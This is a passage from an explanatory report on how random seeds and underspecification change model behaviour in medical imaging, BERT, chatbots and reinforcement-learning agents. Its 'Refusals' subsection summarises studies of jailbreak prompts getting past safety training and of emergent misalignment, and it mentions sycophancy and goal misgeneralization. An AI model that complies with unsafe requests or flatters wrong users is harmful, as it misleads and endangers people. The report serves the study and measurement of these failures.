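Not every medical model varies much between seeds. *Nanopath* (2026) trained models for microscope images of tissue with two recipes and three seeds per recipe. The recipes' overall scores averaged 0.619 and 0.646, with standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004, so the recipe mattered more than the seed. But these averages over a fixed set of tasks don't show how much the same models would vary at a hospital with different equipment. On the tissue slides from an unseen hospital described earlier, models with equal held-out accuracy differed by up to 45 percentage points.

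A single model can also perform differently at different hospitals. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer, a model's sensitivity for one outcome was 0.96 at one centre and 0.63 at another (p = 0.037). The investigators compared several outcomes and patient characteristics, so a single p-value of that size is weak evidence, for the same reason as in the skin study. This difference also can't show whether a retrained copy of the model would have the same weakness. To find out, a team has to test several copies at each hospital.

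The CLAIM and STARD-AI reporting guidelines cover AI in medical imaging and diagnosis. According to Boumeshed and colleagues, the guidelines call for an explicit description of where the data came from, how investigators split the data, any external test sets and the statistical analysis. Boumeshed and colleagues don't mention retraining with several seeds in their summary of the guidelines, but they recommend it before clinical use, along with independent validation on local data and a calibration check.

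Some recent papers rely on a single training run. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, from October 2026, states that all its results come from one run with unrecorded seeds. In one comparison, an ensemble outlined tumours better than a single model by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the paper acknowledges that a new seed could produce a difference of that size. Its result on withholding uncertain predictions is less affected by this limitation because it describes one finished model's stored predictions, but only repeated runs could show whether a retrained model would behave the same way. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between seeds when estimating how often claims that one medical imaging model beats another are false.

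## Language models

Engineers build most language models, like many medical image models, in two stages, each with its own random seed. In pretraining, they train a network to predict missing words in a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. The pretraining seed determines the initial weights and the order of the text. The fine-tuning seed determines the order of the examples and, if the task needs a new final layer, that layer's initial weights. Pretraining costs far more, so most teams download a pretrained model and only fine-tune it.

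Much of the evidence on seeds comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT-Base 100 times on the MNLI dataset, changing only the fine-tuning seed. MNLI is used for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither.

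In MNLI, sentences that follow from the first tend to share many of its words. A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. HANS, a stress test, includes pairs for which three shortcuts of this kind give the wrong answer:

| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All its words appear in the first sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
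| Its words appear there in an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Its words form a complete clause there | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples, and any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of them on average. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy couldn't reliably tell subject from object. The variation was concentrated in one of the six main HANS categories, where the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy in the other five categories was reasonably consistent across copies.

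The copies that did relatively well in this category seem to be a different kind of solution from those that failed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up research that found the two groups in separate basins, so the loss rises between one group's weights and the other's.

### Five pretraining runs

McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT all came from one pretraining run. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large five times on the same text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. The 100 fine-tuned models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out MNLI examples.

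Their accuracy varied much more on HANS and on most of a second set of stress tests, which alter ordinary examples by adding spelling errors or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Held-out accuracy usually predicted these results poorly. The rank correlation was 0.07 for HANS, and the 95% interval included zero for nine of the twelve stress tests. The exceptions were the two spelling tests, at 0.40 and 0.43, and one test with added irrelevant text, at 0.33.

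Noise in the held-out score again accounts for part of this. McCoy and colleagues' copies disagreed on 6.9% of 9,815 examples, so the limited size of the test set alone could produce an SD of up to $\sqrt{0.069/19{,}630}$, or 0.19 points. The copies' scores had a range of 1.2 points, which suggests an actual SD of about 0.24, so most of the variation in held-out accuracy could be noise.

To find out whether the pretraining seed matters separately, D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between the five groups of models with the variation inside them. Their statistic, $F$, is close to 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect. With 20 models in each group, it also gives a rough estimate of the share of the variance that comes from pretraining:

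$$\text{share} \approx \frac{F-1}{F-1+20}.$$

The shares below were calculated for this report from the published values of $F$.

| Measurement | $F$ | Share from pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 1.7 | 3% |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.0 | 36% |
| Spelling errors, same genres | 25.1 | 55% |

Five pretraining runs are too few to pin these shares down. For HANS, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 67%.

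In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) provided better evidence by pretraining BERT-Base 25 times. After fine-tuning on MNLI, two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of ordinary examples, compared with 90.1% for two models from different runs. On HANS pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, agreement was 88.3% within a run and 81.9% between runs. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

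### Gender and occupation

A team that uses a language model to compare sentences may require that its scores don't depend on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with models that rate how similar two sentences are. For each occupation, they calculated a difference such as

$$\text{sim}(\text{a woman is walking},\ \text{a doctor is walking}) - \text{sim}(\text{a man is walking},\ \text{a doctor is walking}).$$

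The correlation between these differences and the percentage of women in each occupation, according to US employment statistics, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. Yet all the models did about equally well on the ordinary task, where their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

In a second task, models had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. Held-out accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found values from 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of pronoun model, so changing only the seeds varied the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. In both tasks, more accurate models had little or no tendency towards stronger gender correlations. A team could therefore look for a model with a weak correlation without expecting to lose much accuracy.

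Sellam and colleagues found a wider range of correlations on a similar pronoun test, from 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy stayed near 63%. They trained five pronoun classifiers on top of each pretrained model and averaged the five correlations. These averages had an SD of 0.11 between pretraining runs, compared with 0.05 expected for random groups of five classifiers, so pretraining accounted for most of the variation. By the formula above, its share in D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun task was only about 26%. One likely reason for the difference is that Sellam and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier, so the second seed affected less of the model.

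Sellam and colleagues also show how to compare two training methods when both the seeds and the test examples are limited. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the pretraining seeds, with repeats allowed.
2. Draw a random sample of the test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods on these samples.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and see how often the difference changes sign.

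They applied it to two ways of weakening gender correlations by training on text in which "he" and "she" had been randomly swapped. Pretraining from scratch on this text gave an average correlation of 0.19, and adding it at the end of ordinary pretraining gave 0.26. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the test examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Resampling only the seeds, which ignores the small size of the test set, would have given far too much confidence that the first method was better.

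### Generative models

Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares models pretrained with ten different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and in both the training loss had jumped suddenly, which an engineer watching the loss would have noticed.

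Individual answers were less stable. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, that means giving the same answer about 62% of the time. These models were small and often wrong, so they could disagree on many questions, whereas two models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10%.

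Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small or too poorly made to show real differences.

Some behaviour hardly depends on the seed. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained three small generative models with different seeds on each of 96 artificial languages, then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. On four tests of basic word order, accuracy averaged 100.0% over all 288 models, which leaves almost no room for differences between seeds. Word order appears in every sentence of the training text, so a model that got it wrong would also have a higher training loss. Accuracy was lower on rarer constructions. For one of them it averaged 69%, which could hide large differences between seeds.

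### Refusals

Developers fine-tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Measuring how refusals depend on the training seed is harder than measuring accuracy, because the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the chatbot always picks the most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Asking the same model many times can average out this randomness, but it doesn't show how a retrained model would behave.

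Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the two kinds of randomness separately. They fine-tuned two models on harmless question-and-answer data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models fulfil more unsafe requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the condition with the widest gap, the share fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, but the seed typically had a smaller effect.

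In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) extended the question to pretraining. They started from billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 text collections, with three seeds for each collection. They then gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, which produced 150 models. To average out sampling randomness, they collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training.

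For every pair of models, they correlated the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt. Even identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly when each rate is based on 20 responses. Chang and colleagues therefore estimated each model's reliability, $\rho$, by comparing its odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, and corrected the measured correlation $r$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

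| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
| --- | --- |
| One pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The pretraining text and seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| Only the pretraining text | 0.811 |
| Neither text nor run | 0.779 |

Which prompts got past a model's safety training depended much more on the pretraining run than on the safety-training seed. Changing the pretraining text as well made little further difference. Repeated runs with the same seed were only slightly more alike than runs with different seeds. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that training amplifies tiny differences in arithmetic until the networks differ about as much as those from any two runs.

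The text collection accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in the overall rate at which models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, all with wide intervals. When Chang and colleagues compared two text collections using only one model from each, 23% of the time they got the opposite ranking to the one they got using the full set of models.

The program that graded the responses often missed refusals, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. By these labels, models from the same run were still more alike than models from different runs, but the estimate was much less precise.

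There is less evidence about other safety-related behaviour. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on such advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower training loss, which suggests that the effect is stable. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Neither study isolates the effect of the random seed. There also appears to be no published seed comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

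### What cost has prevented

Pretraining BERT-Base once took Sellam and colleagues about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's machine learning chips. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten seven-billion-parameter runs that each took about 15,000 hours on A100 GPUs, and say they limited their own models to one billion parameters because of cost. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million for the same reason. There appears to be no published set of repeated pretraining runs for the much larger models behind leading chatbots, so it is unknown whether two such runs would differ as much in what they refuse as the small models did.

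A team that builds on a released model can repeat the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, which could mislead the team about refusals. If Chang and colleagues had repeated only the safety training, they would have seen correlations of about 0.98 and might have concluded that chance hardly affects which prompts a model refuses. When a supplier releases a newly pretrained version, even one trained on the same text, the team should repeat its safety tests.

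## Reinforcement learning agents

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error rather than from examples with known answers. The model, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a maze, which gives it observations and sometimes a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, such as one attempt at the maze, and training changes the policy to increase the average return. Most of what researchers know about seeds in RL comes from video games and simulated robots.

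Training an agent with a new random seed can change its training return, which an engineer can see. When a new seed leaves the return the same but changes how the agent behaves in a new environment, the training pipeline is underspecified.

### Why runs diverge

In supervised learning, every run usually gets the same examples, perhaps in a different order, but an RL agent creates its own examples by acting. In a maze, an agent that finds the exit early collects more data about the way out than one that wanders into a corner. A small early difference between runs therefore changes the later data as well as the weights.

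*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that too much training on the first few interactions can ruin all later learning. Such an agent still collects data that are good enough to learn from, but it can no longer use them. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research attributes the problem less to early overfitting than to measurable faults in the network, such as units that have stopped responding.

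Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether early luck explains why scores vary between training runs. They trained one agent 40 times on each of five simulated robot tasks, chosen because their results were known to vary widely. On a walking task, most of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. They then trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and first experience but no other source of randomness. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so the initial weights and first experience weren't the cause of the spread.

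In the failed runs, the network's outputs had become so large that the function limiting the size of each action was nearly flat, which left almost no gradient to learn from. A combination of fixes, including rescaling one layer, cut the average SD across 21 tasks to less than a third and raised the average reward. Much of the variance therefore came from a repairable fault in the method. Fixing the seed does not remove all variance, since *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) found that the training time of a Go-playing agent varied considerably even between runs with the same seed.

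### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a standard algorithm, to train a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same settings but different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the returns in each group. The two averages differed enough to look like the results of different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

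That p-value can be taken at face value only if they fixed the split before seeing the results. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and putting the five best runs together will make almost any algorithm look like two different ones. Even if they chose the split afterwards, the practical warning about small numbers of runs still holds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep RL papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. A published comparison of two algorithms could easily have set five lucky runs of one against five unlucky runs of the other.

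Returns also varied with the code used: three implementations of TRPO with networks of the same size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, with standard errors between 140 and 317. An engineer who varies only the seed won't see this difference, although she may have chosen her implementation for no particular reason.

### Summarizing five runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends two tools for experiments with few runs. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. A bootstrap interval shows how much a summary, such as this mean, might change with new runs. To calculate the interval, the engineer draws as many runs as the experiment had, with repeats allowed as in the Multi-Bootstrap, and calculates the summary for that sample. She does this several thousand times and takes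 the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose five runs have returns of 200, 760, 850, 880 and 910. A quarter of five is 1.25, which rounds down to one, so the interquartile mean drops one run at each end and averages 760, 850 and 880. There are only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible bootstrap samples, so the intervals below are exact.

| Summary | Value | 95% bootstrap interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
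| Mean | 720 | 454 to 886 |
| Median | 850 | 200 to 910 |
| Interquartile mean | 830 | 387 to 900 |

The interquartile mean is closer than the mean to a typical run's result, but its interval is no narrower. Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often training fails, since one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.5% to 72%.

The method works better with many tasks. In that case, the engineer resamples the runs within each task separately (a "stratified" bootstrap) and calculates one interquartile mean from all the scores. With five runs on each of 26 games, that is the average of the middle half of 130 scores. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games. Comparing median scores reliably took 50 to 100 runs per game, while the interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals from the same data. The bootstrap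 intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

They also re-examined results on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. For several published improvements, the new algorithm had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the old one on a randomly chosen game.

### Equal returns, different goals

A team can see that a run with a return of 200 has failed and discard it, but returns don't help the team choose among agents that all do well in training.

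In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

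The behaviour was consistent across seeds, as a structural failure would be, but an agent that went for the coin would have earned the same training return. Training therefore consistently favoured one of several adequate solutions. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to reach coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level.

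In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this in smaller mazes, which cut training from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes and let them train over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment the agents differed only in the seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes.

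When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents again went to the gem, though several showed no preference. When it contained a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went to the line and others to the gem, and most still moved through the maze efficiently.

The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and its training return will be the same. As with the mole classifier, two features always occur together in training. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the agents with a clear preference split about evenly between the two. An agent's choice between these lines only partly predicted its choice between a yellow gem and a red line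 ($R^2 = 0.56$), so the seed must affect something else as well.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competently and consistently went to a white gem instead of a yellow line. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so sampling noise had a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points and can't explain a strong preference. If the true rate of such agents is 1 in 512, a team that trains ten agents has a 2% chance of getting one.

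### What a few training levels leave open

Two policies get the same return on a set of levels if they act alike in every situation they meet there, however differently they act elsewhere. In supervised learning, the training distribution determines which inputs count, but in RL the policy also affects this, so a skilled agent may never meet the situations that follow a mistake.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, demonstrate underspecification with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its type until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. A fully trained agent names every training picture correctly on its first guess, so its return is zero whatever it would do after a wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues compared three agents with the same training performance: after a wrong guess, one repeated the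 same answer, one guessed at random and one tried its next most likely answer. The agent that repeated its answer, which came from a standard RL algorithm, did worst on new pictures.

For example, suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, there are ten types of clothing, and the game stops after 20 guesses. The agent that repeats itself loses 20 points on each of the other 10% of pictures, or 2 points per picture on average, while the agent that eliminates wrong answers loses at most 9 points on each, or at most 0.9 on average.

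Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as one of hidden information. Many environments $M$ are consistent with the training data $D$, and the agent has to act without knowing which one it is in. If the assumed prior over environments is right, the expected test return of a policy $\pi$ is an average over all of them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi)\mid D\big].$$

Standard training instead maximizes the return on the training levels as if no other levels were possible, which can even favour a policy that does worse on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a map, which worked every time in the zoos where it trained. Training will choose the map, but if the robot can read fewer than 95% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better.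 Their proposed remedy of training several policies together improved results on several Procgen games.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers use RL to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes an answer more likely if its score $r_i$ is above the group's average, using the difference

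$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

The model trains on its own answers, so runs can diverge as they do in games. In *WinDOM* (2026), for example, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and how its answers were sampled.

*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), *QLPO* (2026), *MLToolBench* (2026) and *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) each report three runs. The table shows some of their results.

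| Source | Measure | Mean | SD between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Momentum for Reasoning* | MATH-500 accuracy | 75.5% | 0.4 points |
| *Momentum for Reasoning* | AIME 2024 accuracy | 28.9% | 1.4 points |
| *MLToolBench* | Success on machine learning tasks | 47.9% | 1.0 points |
| *Never Stop Thinking* | Multi-hop questions | 64% | 6 points |
| *Never Stop Thinking* | Multiple choice | 72% | 12 points |
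| *QLPO* | Accuracy over five tests | 68.7% | 0.5 points |
| *QLPO* | Length of response, tokens | 9,256 | 1,076 |

A standard deviation (SD) from three runs is very uncertain, and part of it may come from the test rather than from training. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly without retraining them and report SDs of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on small tests such as AIME. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations of each model. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), one model's average over several tests had an SD of 0.20 points across three training runs, but its AIME score had an SD of 5.10.

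The seed can also change which method scores higher. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO using three seeds. On first-attempt accuracy, the new method scored higher with one seed and lower with two. On the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, it scored 2.3 to 4.4 points higher with all three. If the methods were equally good, the new one would still score higher with all three seeds one time in eight.

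The last two rows of the table are closer to underspecification. Three runs had nearly equal accuracy, but the SD of their response lengths was 12% of the mean, which affects the model's cost and speed. Other behaviour also varies. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured whether a model gives the same answer when a problem is presented differently. A new seed changed the result by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the effect of an extra reward for consistency was within that range. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of "behavioral dependence", which is used to study whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

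These experiments probably understate the possible variation, because runs like those in *WinDOM* and *MLToolBench* all start from the same fine-tuned model. Little is known about variation among the largest runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which few teams could afford to repeat.

### What to report

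The number of runs should depend on the size of the difference that matters. If the SD between runs is $\sigma$, detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each. With an SD of 5 points, that means about 16 runs for a difference of 5 points and about 98 for a difference of 2. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents with 20 seeds in eight simulated environments and found that three seeds couldn't settle which method was best. It reports ten in its main results, which still left an interval of about 30% on the hardest tasks. A report should also state what the seed changed, and whether the runs shared a starting model.

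Researchers should report every run's final score, including those of failed runs, because choosing the best run, or the best moment within each run, makes a method look better than it is. An average may also not match any individual run. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), most seeds learned to earn high rewards in a game called Trust-and-Split, while two ended at the reward for always betraying the other player. Breaking scores down by difficulty can reveal differences that averages hide. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained five models on problems of different difficulty. The models' average scores were nearly identical, but their scores on the hardest problems differed greatly.

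Finally, the engineer should test every agent in environments it didn't train on, including levels where the intended goal and the likely shortcuts lead to different places. New levels from the same generator are not enough, because an agent that always runs right will pass any CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end. For each agent, she should record how efficiently it moves and where it goes, since the return alone doesn't show whether a low score comes from poor skills or the wrong goal.

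## When held-out accuracy does predict accuracy under shift

Most of the evidence for underspecification comes from comparing models with nearly equal held-out accuracy. When held-out accuracy differs widely, the models that score higher on it often also score higher under shift. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found that on many datasets, accuracy under shift could be predicted almost exactly from held-out accuracy. This finding, called accuracy on the line, is the strongest evidence that an ordinary held-out test can help an engineer choose a model for new conditions.

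### The line

For each pair of datasets, Miller and colleagues trained many models on one, measured their accuracy on held-out examples from it and on the other dataset, and plotted each model as a point. The models ranged from logistic regression and random forests to large neural networks.

They plotted both accuracies on the probit scale. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is the $z$ for which $\Phi(z) = a$, so accuracies of 50%, 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.9% become roughly 0, 1, 2 and 3. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a small gain in accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors. On this scale the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

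| Training data | Data under shift | $R^2$ | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
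| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early, or using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved models along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not off it. Models usually did worse under shift than on held-out data, but they ranked in almost the same order on both. If deployment differs from training by one of these shifts, choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy is a good strategy.

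*CNS-Bench* (2025) found the same pattern when it tested image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the image. Larger models were more accurate under shift, but size no longer helped after controlling for held-out accuracy. In one family of models, the remaining correlation between size and accuracy under shift was −0.36.

Pretrained models can depart from the line that relates held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training did better under shift than their held-out accuracy predicted, but such models returned to the usual line after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned models followed a different line. An engineer should therefore mark on the plot which models share the same kind of pretraining.

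### Why a random shift produces a line

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple case. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an input $x$ has $d$ dimensions. Within each class, the inputs form a round Gaussian cloud with centre $y\mu$ and SD $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

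Here $\alpha$ shrinks or stretches the original signal, $\gamma$ changes the noise, and $\beta$ is the size of a push in a direction $\Delta$, drawn at random from all directions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^{\mathsf T}x$. Its accuracy on the original data is $\Phi\big(\theta^{\mathsf T}\mu/(\|\theta\|\sigma)\big)$. Substituting the shifted values gives

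$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\mathsf T}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The last term depends on how far the push lines up with the classifier's weights. Training on the original data gives the classifier no information about $\Delta$, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

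$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Miller and colleagues simulated this with $d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma \approx 0.032$. With these values, the line predicts 87.5% accuracy under shift for a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy. The actual accuracy under shift typically deviates from this by about one percentage point, and lies between 84.5% and 90.1% with 95% probability. So even when the theorem holds, two classifiers with equal held-out accuracy can differ by a point or two under shift.

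The result assumes that the shift is unrelated to the weights. In the random features model described earlier, the harmful vector pointed along one model's own stray direction, which breaks this assumption. Removing the rulers from the mole classifier's images also breaks it, because some of the models rely on the rulers.

### Tissue slides and noisy images

In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, held-out accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital do not follow a line. Models with 95% held-out accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and $R^2$ over all the models was 0.40. Miller and colleagues then trained each design ten times and averaged the results, but $R^2$ was still 0.39, so differences between random seeds can't fully explain the spread. Designs with equal held-out accuracy also differed from each other in accuracy at the new hospital.

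Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. When Miller and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training images to imitate this, accuracy at the new hospital rose and $R^2$ increased to 0.77. Averaging over ten seeds then raised $R^2$ to 0.95. This suggests that the models' unspecified response to colour had caused much of the scatter, and chance in training much of the rest. However, all these models had fairly high held-out accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same linear trend.

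The test set may also have contributed, because its many image patches from the new hospital come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide resemble each other. To study this effect, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller set of original photographs. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class but much better with hundreds, where $R^2$ reached 0.94.

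Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relationship, and the Gaussian theory offers an explanation. Suppose the original data vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the noise adds the same variance $s^2$ in every direction. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, the variance of the score grows by the factor

$$1 + \frac{s^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\theta}.$$

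This factor differs between classifiers. It is large for a classifier that puts heavy weight on directions in which the original images hardly vary, even if its held-out accuracy is excellent. If the covariance of the noise is proportional to that of the data, the factor is the same for every classifier and the linear relationship holds again. When Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks, $R^2$ was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that matched the covariance of the images.

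### The reply to D'Amour and colleagues

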